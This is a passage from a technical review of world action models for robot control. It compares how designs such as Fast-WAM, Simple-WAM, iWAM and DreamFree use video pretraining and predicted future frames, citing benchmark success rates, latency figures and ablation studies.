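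LingBot-VA 2.0 runs only part of its network at each step. It predicts the future while the robot is still moving and corrects itself with each new camera image. Zhang and colleagues report a peak rate of 225 Hz, which may not be comparable to DreamZero's 7 Hz because DreamZero's figure counts whole chunks of 48 commands. They also report that LingBot-VA 2.0 can adapt to a task from 10 to 15 demonstrations.

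AgiBot, the company that makes the G1, followed a similar path. Its first GE-Act model, described in *Genie Envisioner* by Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), used a lightweight module to turn a video model's internal representations into actions. AgiBot calls GE-Act 2.0 a "native" world action model, the same term that Robbyant uses. The company announced it on 9 September 2026 as the first systematic test of how to pretrain and scale up such a model, according to 每日经济新闻's *智元发布原生世界—动作模型GE-Act 2.0* (2026). The accompanying paper, *GE-Act 2.0* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), is also about scaling. Ye and colleagues had left the question of scaling open, since their evidence on size came from two models.

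Runway, a company known for its video generators, stayed closer to DreamZero's approach. Its Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, predicts video and actions together, and builds on the same video pretraining as Runway's other models. Runway released the weights on 11 November 2026 for anyone to use and modify, including commercially. In Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model succeeds in 46.2% of 1,200 trials on RoboLab-120, a simulation benchmark. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. The lead over FLUX 3 Action could be due to chance, but the lead over π0.5 is too large for that. Praxis-1 can run on a computer small enough to mount on the robot.

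All these successors changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. *OpenWAM* (2026), from Stanford University, is an attempt to fix this by building different ways of combining video and action on one shared video model.

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) makes one clean comparison between sources of video. Runway trained models from scratch on either web video or video of remotely controlled robots, then fine-tuned them to place objects. The average placement error was 16.1 centimetres after web video and 16.0 after robot video. Both errors are too large for the models to be much use, but the result supports the idea that ordinary video can replace robot footage in pretraining. The comparison doesn't show how much either kind of video adds to what a model could learn from images and text.

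## Do world action models generalize better than other robot models?

Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero generalised more than twice as well as VLAs, but they chose and trained the VLAs themselves. Other teams have since compared world action models with VLAs on shared benchmarks. Generalising here can mean repeating a familiar task in an altered scene, such as putting a mug on a shelf under a red lamp, or doing a task that no demonstration showed. World action models do fairly well at the first but have so far done badly at the second.

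### Familiar tasks in altered scenes

The best models now succeed in well over 90% of trials on LIBERO's 40 standard tasks, which makes them hard to tell apart. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) therefore alters the scenes in seven ways, and models usually train only on the original demonstrations before they are tested on these changes. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They ran each task 50 times under each kind of change. In the camera test, for example, the head camera moves up to 15% closer and turns by up to five degrees about each axis. In the language test, "Click the bell" might become "Press down on the service bell".

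The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models. π0.5 is a VLA, while LingBot-VA, GE-Act and Cosmos-Policy are world action models. MOTUS is a hybrid that contains a video generator but produces its actions through a vision-language model.

| What changes | RoboTwin: π0.5 | RoboTwin: MOTUS | RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | LIBERO: π0.5 | LIBERO: GE-Act | LIBERO: Cosmos-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
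| Nothing | 78.4 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 94.4 | 98.5 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 84.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Clutter and object positions | 56.8 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Blur, fog and other noise | 64.9 | 43.1 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| Background | 71.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 74.4 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Camera position | 45.6 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 60.7 | 75.8 |
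| Robot's starting pose | 27.6 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 63.3 |

On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA came first in five of the seven altered conditions, with its largest leads over π0.5 in lighting and clutter. On LIBERO-Plus, however, π0.5 scored highest overall at 85.7%, ahead of Cosmos-Policy at 82.2% and GE-Act at 80.3%. The two world action models beat most of the other VLAs, but noise was the only condition in which both beat π0.5.

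Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining helps with noise, lighting and clutter but does little when the geometry changes. This makes sense, because new lighting doesn't change the correct movement, while turning the camera changes how every movement looks in the image. MOTUS is a partial exception. It handled new starting poses far better than LingBot-VA, so having a video generator doesn't by itself determine how well a model handles them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) offers some support for the clutter result, finding that world action models often disturbed irrelevant objects less than VLAs did.

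Backgrounds caused problems for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues found that Cosmos-Policy's predicted frames removed the noise from the moving arm, but some unusual backgrounds led to badly distorted scenes. In *Robust-WAM*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the compressed code in which most video generators work, because it preserves texture and lighting that are irrelevant to the action. They added a training loss that ties the action part of the model to the output of an image-recognition network, which is less sensitive to such details. With this loss, the success rate of Fast-WAM, another world action model, rose from 49.7% to 58.9% on LIBERO-Plus.

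### What else differed between the models

Much of LingBot-VA's lead on RoboTwin has little to do with robustness. It led π0.5 by 13.7 points in unaltered scenes and by an average of 15.8 points across the seven altered conditions. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, but used the developers' released versions of LingBot-VA and MOTUS.

The altered RoboTwin scenes were not entirely new either, because the RoboTwin 2.0 training set has 500 demonstrations in randomised scenes for every 50 in plain ones. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, trained LingBot-VA with and without the randomised demonstrations. Its success rate in randomised scenes was 84.2% with them and 19.2% without, so video pretraining alone did not make the model robust.

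Pretraining data also differed. π0.5 was trained on a wide range of robot recordings and web data, while Cosmos-Policy needed only light fine-tuning after its video pretraining. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that video can replace much of the varied robot data. But the video generator was also trained on a huge dataset, and the study didn't compare the two kinds of pretraining with everything else held equal. The video generators inside the world action models also ranged from 2 to 5.3 billion parameters. DreamZero, with 14 billion, was too expensive to retrain for the benchmarks, so the study didn't test its developers' claims.

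The same model can get very different scores. π0 scored 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus in an earlier test and 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran it again. LingBot-VA scored 69.5% in *Faster-WAM* (2026) and 35.1% when Zhao and colleagues trained it. These differences are much larger than the 3.5-point gap between π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy.

Unsurprisingly, later comparisons disagree. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model that scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, without large-scale pretraining on robot data. *OpenWAM* found no substantial overall gap between world action models and VLAs across its benchmarks. World action models did better in familiar conditions and VLAs did better in altered ones, the reverse of what advocates of video pretraining would expect. *OpenWAM* also found that enough varied pretraining data could make up for either weakness.

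The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same hardware, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce 50 commands, GE-Act took 300 milliseconds for 36, and Cosmos-Policy took 390 milliseconds for 16. LingBot-VA can produce 32 commands in 480 milliseconds with the settings meant for real robots, but its RoboTwin results came from a setting with many more denoising steps, which took 5.2 seconds to produce little more than one second of movement. A simulator can pause during that computation, but objects around a real robot may keep moving.

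### Changing one part at a time

To find out what video contributes, a researcher has to change only the video part of a model. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *VLANeXt Family*. They ran more than 500 experiments to find a good recipe for a VLA, then replaced its vision-language model with the video generator Wan2.2 and tested the versions on standard LIBERO.

| Pretrained model | What it learned to predict | Success on LIBERO |
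|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | Actions | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | Actions | 98.4% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | Actions | 95.6% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | Actions and video | 98.2% |

Swapping in the video generator made the robot perform worse unless the model also learned to predict video during robot training. The version that did so performed slightly better than the original VLA, though the difference could be due to chance, and about as well as the VLA closest to it in size. A generator's training on internet video therefore doesn't automatically improve a robot's actions. But Wu and colleagues didn't test these versions on LIBERO-Plus, so the comparison doesn't show how well they handle altered scenes.

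They did test future prediction in altered scenes while developing the VLA, though only on the spatial part of LIBERO-Plus. Training the VLA to predict a future image as well raised its success rate from 87.7% to 90.3% but nearly tripled the training compute. Another addition raised the success rate to 93.1% with almost no extra compute. It splits the predicted and recorded movements into slow and fast components before comparing them, and gives the slow ones more weight so that the model doesn't learn to copy jitter. Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist had earlier produced a much larger gain than either, from 56.2% to 80.5%. Someone comparing finished systems could easily mistake the effects of differences like these for an effect of video.

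Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, trained policies under matched conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, a policy that learned only to imitate actions succeeded 78.0% of the time, and one that also learned to predict future frames succeeded 81.2%. Predicting frames helped most when the camera was moved, by 13.3 percentage points, but did not help with new layouts or starting poses. Learning to predict video therefore does not inevitably lead to poor results with moved cameras, like those of LingBot-VA and MOTUS.

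Tang and colleagues also used RoboCasa-GR1, in which a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands does 24 tasks in conditions like those in its training data. The policy that learned only actions did best on this benchmark. They conclude that predicting video makes a policy more robust but takes capacity away from familiar tasks. However, the two benchmarks also differ in their robots and tasks, which may explain part of the contrast, and Wu and colleagues found that video prediction helped their video-based model on standard LIBERO.

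The team used real-robot data from DROID, the public collection of demonstrations on which DreamZero's Franka version was trained. They held some kinds of task out of training and measured how closely each policy predicted the recorded commands for those tasks. Learning to predict video raised the share of command values within 0.1 of the recorded value, on a normalised scale, from 49.9% to 51.8%. The test did not run the policies on a robot, and a policy that matched most of the commands could still drop an object by opening the gripper too early.

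In another experiment, they altered the predicted frames that two policies use to choose actions. Mixing in noise changed the actions by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the two future frames changed the actions by 13 to 14% on LIBERO-Plus and greatly reduced success. These policies seem to depend more on the order of events than on an exact picture, although even the strongest noise left about half the original signal.

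### Plausible videos that a robot can't carry out

Accurate generated frames matter much more when the robot has little other information. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained two video generators, Cosmos and Wan2.2, on tasks from LIBERO, then had them generate videos of tasks missing from the training data. An inverse dynamics model converted each video into movements for a simulated robot to carry out.

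Such a test is only informative if the inverse dynamics model works on unfamiliar tasks. One that has practised in the test environment might compensate for mistakes in the video, and one that has not might fail even when the video is right. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a model called AoE and trained it on 9,637 hours of recordings that excluded the test tasks. It receives two frames and the robot's current state, and predicts the gripper's movement as the camera sees it. The output includes the start and end points in the image, the change in distance from the camera, the rotation, and whether the gripper closes. Fixed geometry then gives the end point in space:

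$$\mathbf{p} = z\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the pixel coordinates, $z$ is the depth, and $K$ describes the camera's lens and image size. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the gripper is one metre away, a shift of 50 pixels to the right is a movement of ten centimetres. A final step converts the camera's coordinates to the robot's. With this design, the network doesn't have to learn where each laboratory puts the origin of its coordinate system. In one comparison on unseen tasks, a version that predicted positions in the robot's coordinates never succeeded, while AoE succeeded 29.2% of the time.

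With videos of real demonstrations, AoE succeeded on 57.0% of trials across LIBERO. Even replaying the recorded commands succeeded on only 72.3%, so AoE achieved most of the success possible. With videos generated by Cosmos and Wan2.2, it succeeded on 0.4% and 0.3% of trials, respectively. Allowing 50 attempts at each trial raised these rates to only 5.9% and 4.6%.

The videos usually looked fine. Zhao and colleagues showed 200 from each source to people who didn't know which source a video came from or whether the robot had succeeded.

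| Source of the video | Looks plausible | Appears to complete the task | Robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstration | 97.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 77.0% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Wan2.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 0.5% |
| Cosmos, retrained with AoE | 89.5% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| Wan2.2, retrained with AoE | 88.0% | 77.5% | 47.0% |

The generated clips apparently showed the right events for a new task but did not place the gripper precisely enough. To test how much this precision mattered, the team shifted the gripper relative to the object by four pixels in short clips of real demonstrations. Success fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, though people still found 86% of the clips plausible. A similar edit to the background hardly affected success. In generated clips, pasting the real image over the area where the gripper meets the object raised success from 1.5% to 32.0%, while pasting it over the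 background raised success only to 3.0%.

An ordinary video loss gives a few wrong pixels at the fingertips no more weight than a few wrong pixels on the wall. The team therefore retrained the generators with an added loss that depends on the movement AoE recovers from the picture:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(o_t,\hat o_{t+i}) - f(o_t,o_{t+i})\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(o_t,\hat o_{t+i}) - v^*\rVert^2$$

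Here $f$ is AoE's output for a pair of frames, $\hat o_{t+i}$ is the generated frame, $o_{t+i}$ is the real one, and $v^*$ is the correct output for the recorded action. AoE stays frozen. A mistake in the picture doesn't add to this loss unless it changes the recovered movement. Across LIBERO, success rose to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos, close to the 57.0% for real videos.

Most of the improvement from retraining the generators is probably real, rather than a result of their learning to produce pictures that suit AoE. When the team used two other inverse dynamics models to infer actions from Wan2.2's videos on LIBERO-Plus, retraining raised success from 1.8% to 26.8% with one model and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other.

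The near-zero scores overstate how badly world action models do on new tasks. In this test, the robot follows a video generated from the opening scene, whereas DreamZero receives real camera images after every chunk. Fast-WAM, which outputs its own actions, succeeded on 11.2% of trials on the unseen tasks, and on 23.6% after training with the added loss and a small extra term for the gripper's appearance. That is still far below its 97.6% on LIBERO tasks it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a VLA on the same unseen tasks, so their results don't show which type of model does better on new tasks.

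Training on 50 demonstrations of each target task also closed most of the gap. Even without the new loss, Cosmos then produced videos that the robot could carry out 54.2% of the time. General video training may be enough for a model to learn that a mug should end up on the shelf, but grasping the handle seems to require either demonstrations of that task or a loss that rewards precision. DreamZero failed in the opposite way with the marker and the oven, where the arm accurately carried out the wrong plan.

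### Controlling a robot without a video generator

Robots are also making progress without a clear contribution from generated frames. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is for the complete system, so it can't show whether predicting the future contributed.

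In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A model can evidently control a robot usefully without being built as a world action model. But the robot and tasks differ from those in LIBERO and RoboTwin, so the score doesn't show whether such a model would perform better than a world action model when the camera is moved or the task is unfamiliar.

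## Must the robot generate the future while it acts? Fast-WAM and its critics

DreamZero performed almost as well with a single denoising step, even though the future frames in its input were then pure noise. If a robot can act well without a clear picture of the future, video prediction may be useful only in training. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with a world action model that learns to predict video during training but generates none while the robot runs. The paper reported that this model did about as well as models that generate future frames while acting. By November 2026, other teams had found that the same design often fails when conditions differ from the training data.

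### Making the future removable

Fast-WAM joins the 5-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.2 to a 1-billion-parameter action network that denoises chunks of 32 commands. Its input has three groups of tokens: the current camera frame, the noisy future frames and the noisy commands. In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention, and a mask sets which groups the tokens in each group can draw on.

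| Tokens | Can use the current frame | Can use future frames | Can use commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Yes | No | No |
| Future frames | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commands | Yes | No | Yes |

The future frames cannot affect how the model processes the current frame or produces the commands, so deleting those frames does not change what the action network computes.

The future frames still matter in training because the model learns to predict them from the features of the current frame, which shapes the same features that the action network reads. When the robot runs, the video network processes the current frame once, and the action network reuses the result in each of its ten denoising steps.

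Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants built on the same generator. The first denoises frames and commands together, as DreamZero does. The second generates the video first and then infers the commands from it, as UniPi does. The third keeps Fast-WAM's design but drops the video loss.

| Version | Video loss in training | Generates the future while running | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
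|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video loss | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss lowered Fast-WAM's score by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Skipping video generation did not lower the RoboTwin score, and it lowered the LIBERO score by less than a point. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

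A towel-folding test on a real robot gave a similar result. The version trained without the video loss succeeded 10% of the time, while the three versions trained with it did far better and performed similarly to one another. The VLA π0.5, which was pretrained on other robot data, did best.

Fast-WAM's small lead in the RoboTwin averages depends on very few tasks. It pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, compared with 51% for the joint version and 54% for the video-first one. Without that task and two others, opening a microwave and putting a can in a basket, both versions that generate the future lead Fast-WAM by about one point on the remaining 47. Removing tasks after seeing the results isn't a fair test of which version is better, however.

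The version without the video loss also started from Wan2.2, so the 8-point difference measures the value of predicting video while learning from robot data, not the value of the generator's earlier training on internet video.

The more serious limitation is that all these tests resembled the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes were familiar from training.

### The same comparison in unfamiliar conditions

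In August, *Faster-WAM* reported that Fast-WAM succeeded on only 49.1% of LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of LIBERO. The paper's own model, which keeps some information about the future while running, reached 73.6%.

In September, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) followed with a broader test in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* They trained one model that generates the future and one that doesn't, with the same generator, data and amount of training. The models differed only in whether the mask let the commands draw on the future frames.

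| Test | With future generation | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.75% | 96.85% | 0.90 |
| Altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% | 13.97 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% | 8.45 |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% | 4.15 |
| Held-out tasks, video only | 69.90% | 5.90% | 64.00 |

For the held-out tasks, the team trained on three of LIBERO's four suites and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each suite. In the video-only condition, they added recordings of the held-out tasks that lacked the robot's commands, and only the video network could learn from these recordings.

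The mask explains why this condition produced such a large gap. When commands can draw on future frames, the action network learns something close to inverse dynamics, a skill that many tasks share. If the video network learns from recordings that the bowl goes on the stove, the action network may already be able to produce the motion. In Fast-WAM, the action network must map the current frame's features directly to commands. Video of a new task may change those features, but no training example shows which commands should follow from the change.

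The 69.90% success rate was achieved under favourable conditions, because the recordings showed the same simulated robot doing exactly the tasks it was tested on. Success ranged from about 95% on two suites to 32% on the long tasks. Without recordings, both models nearly always failed, so generating the future did not by itself enable the robot to do new tasks.

Generating the future doesn't guarantee that a model can learn from video either. After training on video of ten held-out RoboTwin tasks, Zhou and colleagues' joint model scored 47.3% on them, compared with 4.8% for Fast-WAM. But LingBot-VA, which also generates the future, scored only 1.1%.

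### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then used LIBERO's spatial suite to test how much of the future the robot has to generate. They took the model trained with future generation and, without retraining it, stopped denoising its video early, after one to ten steps. From then on, the action network kept using the last set of video features.

The future frames are pure noise in the first denoising step, yet a model that ran only that step beat the model without future frames by 26.4 points in altered scenes, 8.2 with few demonstrations, 13.4 on held-out tasks without data and 89.8 on held-out tasks with video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any condition, and in altered scenes they only lowered success.

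This is possible because the action network reads the video network's internal features rather than its finished picture. To estimate the direction from noise to a plausible clip, the video network must already compute a good deal about what is likely to happen. The later steps mostly turn that prediction into a sharp image.

Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM on this result. While the robot runs, Simple-WAM puts random noise in place of the future frames, runs the video network once and reuses its features for all the action steps. Half of the training examples also use pure noise for the future frames, because that is all the video network will receive for them when the robot runs. The other half use the normal range of noise levels.

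Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, well above the model that generates the future. It also reached 73.6% on held-out LIBERO tasks with video. The changed training schedule may account for some of its lead, so these scores don't show that a clearer future is harmful. π0.5, which was pretrained on much more robot data, scored higher on LIBERO-Plus, at 84.4%.

The team also tested the three designs on a two-armed robot, with partial credit for incomplete attempts.

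| Real-robot test | Fast-WAM | Joint generation | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| New lighting, layout or background | 25.2% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Held-out task, video only | 10.0% | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Fast-WAM did slightly better in familiar conditions but much worse in all others, so a benchmark with only familiar tasks would not have revealed the problem.

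The extra tokens evidently do more than give the network more room to compute. Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros or with learnable tokens and trained the model again. On the spatial suite's held-out tasks with video, success fell from 97.2% to 9.8% with zeros and 10.6% with learned tokens. The network seems to need the kind of input it learned to predict video from.

### What each design costs

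The number of times the large video network runs accounts for most of the difference in speed. Let $K$ be the number of denoising steps, $C_{\text{vid}}$ the time for one pass of the video network with future frames, $C_{\text{cur}}$ the time for one pass with only the current frame, and $C_{\text{act}}$ the time for one step of the action network. The time per chunk is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{joint generation:}\quad & K\,C_{\text{vid}} + K\,C_{\text{act}}\\
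\text{Fast-WAM:}\quad & C_{\text{cur}} + K\,C_{\text{act}}\\
\text{Simple-WAM:}\quad & C_{\text{vid}} + K\,C_{\text{act}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose there are ten steps, a video pass takes 60 milliseconds with future frames and 20 without, and an action step takes 5. Joint generation then takes 600 + 50 = 650 milliseconds, Fast-WAM takes 20 + 50 = 70, and Simple-WAM takes 60 + 50 = 110. A model that finishes the video before starting on the commands needs one more pass to extract features from the finished frames, so it takes 710.

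An arm that receives 15 commands a second would carry out about ten of them using an old view of the scene during a delay of 650 milliseconds, and fewer than two during a delay of 110 milliseconds. Keeping the future frames as noise takes 40 milliseconds longer than deleting them, and denoising them adds another 540.

Zhou and colleagues measured 286.9 milliseconds for joint generation, 62.0 for Fast-WAM and 74.7 for Simple-WAM on one graphics card. If the formulas hold exactly, a video pass took about 24 milliseconds with future frames and 11 without, and each action step took about 5. Simple-WAM's ten action steps would then take about twice as long as its single video pass, so further savings would have to come mainly from the action network.

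### iWAM: noise that matches the recorded future

LIBERO's scenes and demonstrations vary much less than what a robot meets in ordinary rooms. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (November 2026) trained Fast-WAM and a video-first model on DROID's real demonstrations, then compared them in environments absent from the training data, on three tasks in simulation and three on a real arm.

| Task | Fast-WAM | Video first |
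|---|---|---|
| Simulation: cube into bowl | 0% | 97.5% |
| Simulation: can into mug | 0% | 92.5% |
| Simulation: banana into bin | 27.5% | 100% |
| **Simulation average** | **9.2%** | **96.7%** |
| Real: three blocks into bowl | 0% | 85% |
| Real: pen from cup to table | 30% | 85% |
| Real: fold towel | 10% | 70% |
| **Real average** | **13.3%** | **80.0%** |

Fast-WAM put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of trials but never put in all three. It also picked up objects unrelated to the instruction, or switched to another object after missing a grasp.

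Part of the gap may come from guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the instruction on a generated video. Kapoor and colleagues used strong guidance for the video-first model, and Fast-WAM has no equivalent setting. This could matter because many of Fast-WAM's failures involved the wrong object. The researchers ruled out a better video network as the explanation for the gap. Fast-WAM's action network succeeded in only 1.7% of simulated trials when it used the video-first model's video network.

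Kapoor and colleagues wanted the video-first model's success without the cost of generating video. Their model, iWAM, replaces the usual velocity with a flow map, which estimates the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path from noise to data:

$$x_s = x_t + (s-t)\,\bar v_{t\to s}(x_t \mid c)$$

Here $x_0$ is noise, $x_1$ is the clean future, and $c$ is the current frame and the instruction. Because the velocity is an average over the stretch, a single step can cover the whole distance. The team trained the map in both directions, so it can also turn a clean future back into the noise that would have produced it. This reverse direction is what makes the training of the action network possible:

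1. The flow map takes the recorded future $x_1$ and finds its matching noise, $x_0 = x_1 - \bar v_{1\to 0}(x_1 \mid c)$.
2. The video network runs once from that noise towards the future.
3. The action network receives the internal features from this pass and learns to produce the recorded commands.

When the robot runs, there is no recorded future, so the software draws random noise instead and runs the video network once. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials. A version with only two action steps succeeded in 91.7% of simulated trials and 85.0% of trials on the real arm, with about a sixth of the video-first model's delay. The video-first model succeeded in 80.0% of the real trials, but with only 60 real trials per model, the difference could easily be chance.

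### Does any noise do?

Simple-WAM uses random noise both in training and when it runs, without finding the noise that matches a recorded future. Kapoor and colleagues, whose method includes that extra step, trained a model similar to Simple-WAM and found that whether the step was necessary depended on the data. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, random noise worked as well as matched noise. On the simulated DROID tasks, the model with random noise succeeded less than 3% of the time.

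Their explanation starts with why ordinary flow matching takes many steps. One full step from pure noise lands on the average of all the possible futures, regardless of the noise sampled. Suppose some demonstrations move a mug around the left side of a vase and others around the right. One pass over noise then represents an average of the two, which doesn't show which way the arm went in the demonstration the action network is learning from. If every demonstration goes left, the average is close to the recorded future and there is no problem.

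DROID's demonstrations seem to vary much more than LIBERO's. When Kapoor and colleagues generated futures from random noise and compared them with the recorded ones, the squared pixel error was over ten times as large on DROID as on LIBERO. This is a rough measure, because pixel errors also depend on what the scenes look like.

Generating the complete future from random noise during training did not solve the problem. The generated video might show the mug moving right while the recorded commands move it left, so the action network would learn from a mismatched pair. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the features must represent one particular future, which during training must be the one the recorded commands produced.

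The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Only half of Simple-WAM's training examples use pure noise, and most of the others contain a partly noised version of the recorded future, which does match the commands. When Zhou and colleagues used pure noise in every example, success on the spatial suite's held-out tasks with video fell from 97.2% to 83.4%. They also trained the video and action networks together, while Kapoor and colleagues trained the video network first and then froze it. Neither team tried Simple-WAM's exact recipe on DROID, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

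Other evidence from DROID suggests that random noise can work there with better training. In *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a real arm in two unfamiliar settings. On easy tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 25% and 31% of trials, while DiT4DiT, which makes one pass over random noise, succeeded in 17% and 8%. The team's own model, FRED, also uses random noise but reached 42% and 53%.

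FRED differs from DiT4DiT in two ways. First, it adds a training loss. A slowly updated copy of the video network processes the real future frames with a little noise added, and the main network learns to produce matching features from pure noise. Second, the video network receives four earlier frames as well as the current one. On a long table-clearing task, progress fell from 43.3% to 21.7% without the added loss and to 28.3% without the earlier frames.

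The benefit of earlier frames fits the explanation by Kapoor and colleagues. If a single frame shows a gripper beside a vase, the gripper could move to either side, but earlier frames that show it already moving left rule out most other futures. The mean future is then more specific, so matching the noise should matter less.

### What "imagining" means without a picture

Researchers often say these models imagine the future, but they use "imagine" for several different processes. DreamZero normally denoises a video that a person could watch. Simple-WAM and iWAM use the positions for future frames but never fill them with a recognisable picture. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) does the same, as its title suggests.

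A video network's features contain information about the future even when the network doesn't generate the future frames. Jang and colleagues trained a small probe to identify the robot's upcoming movement from these features after a single pass over noise. The probe became more accurate as the network trained, but it remained less accurate than a probe given features from the real future frames.

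They also trained several versions of DiT4DiT and measured what correlated with success on simulated kitchen tasks. Success had a correlation of only 0.17 with the quality of one-step generated video, but 0.90 with how well the probe could read future movement from the noise-based features. With so few versions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) likewise found in preliminary tests that features from one denoising step led to more successful actions than features after four. The paper suggests this is because the early step captures the overall motion and later ones add visual detail.

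The word "imagining" doesn't sharply separate these designs. A robot can get most of the benefit of imagining the future without forming a picture of it. Simple-WAM and iWAM both imagine in the broader sense of computing what is likely to happen and using the result to choose an action. Fast-WAM may do some of this too, because its training encourages the features of the current frame to carry information about the future.

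A more useful distinction is whether the model represents one specific future. iWAM's training ties each noise sample to a particular outcome, so in the mug and vase example, one sample might lead the arm left and another right. Simple-WAM's single pass should give something closer to a summary of both routes, leaving its action network to choose between them. That is probably enough when one route is much more common than the other, but when both are common, an action halfway between them would hit the vase.

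Without a picture of the predicted future, people can't check the plan before the robot moves. Software could still generate a video for them, but that would bring back much of the delay. The video also might not match the action, particularly in a model like Simple-WAM, whose features need not represent one specific future.

### Moving the future into the current frame

Several teams have since tried to give a fast model more of what a video generator can predict. The October model *ΔWAM* uses distillation, in which one network learns from the output or features of another. It runs its video network once per chunk without producing a video. FRED's added loss is also a form of distillation. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, FRED made 81.7% progress on the table-clearing task, compared with 61.7% for DreamZero, and took about an eighth as long per chunk.

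At least one new result favours skipping the future frames. *M-WAM* (2026), from November, reports that on RoboTwin a version that skips future denoising succeeded 93.1% of the time, 4 points more than a version that generates the future, and cut the delay from 128 to 81 milliseconds. This agrees with Fast-WAM's original result, and it also comes from familiar conditions. *Bind-WAM* (2026) normally predicts actions directly and generates the future only when it cannot clearly identify which object the instruction refers to.

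The strongest challenge to the critics is DreamFree, which Jo, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models*. Like Fast-WAM, it receives no future frames as input while the robot runs. In training, a frozen video generator processes both the current and the real future frames, and DreamFree's video network learns to predict the generator's features from the current frame alone. This loss directly trains the current frame's features to contain information about the future, while Fast-WAM's video loss improves them only indirectly.

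On RoboCasa-Kitchen, a set of 24 simulated tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded 44.4% of the time with a 5-billion-parameter generator and 44.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. DreamFree reached 58.5% and 71.7% at the same sizes. Without distillation, the larger DreamFree fell to 47.2%, so the distillation loss accounts for most of its lead over Fast-WAM. After training on DROID, DreamFree succeeded in 64% of trials on ten real-world tasks and DreamZero in 56%. Each model had only 50 trials, so that lead could be due to chance, but DreamFree ran almost 18 times as fast as DreamZero.

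Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model must represent the future while it runs, and they took this to require separate places for future frames. DreamFree's results support the first claim but not the second. Fast-WAM seems weak because the current frame's features give its action network too little information about the future, and training can improve those features.

It is less clear whether DreamFree can learn new tasks from video as well as models that keep the future frames. Jo and colleagues trained its video network on recordings of simulated kitchen tasks that combined several familiar skills, without any commands for the combinations. Average success rose from zero to 21.7%, while training on the same videos without distillation brought no improvement. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Simple-WAM's 73.6% on held-out LIBERO tasks. Video training also didn't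 teach the robot movements it had never mastered. A policy that couldn't open a cabinet still failed to put an object inside one after training on videos of the task.

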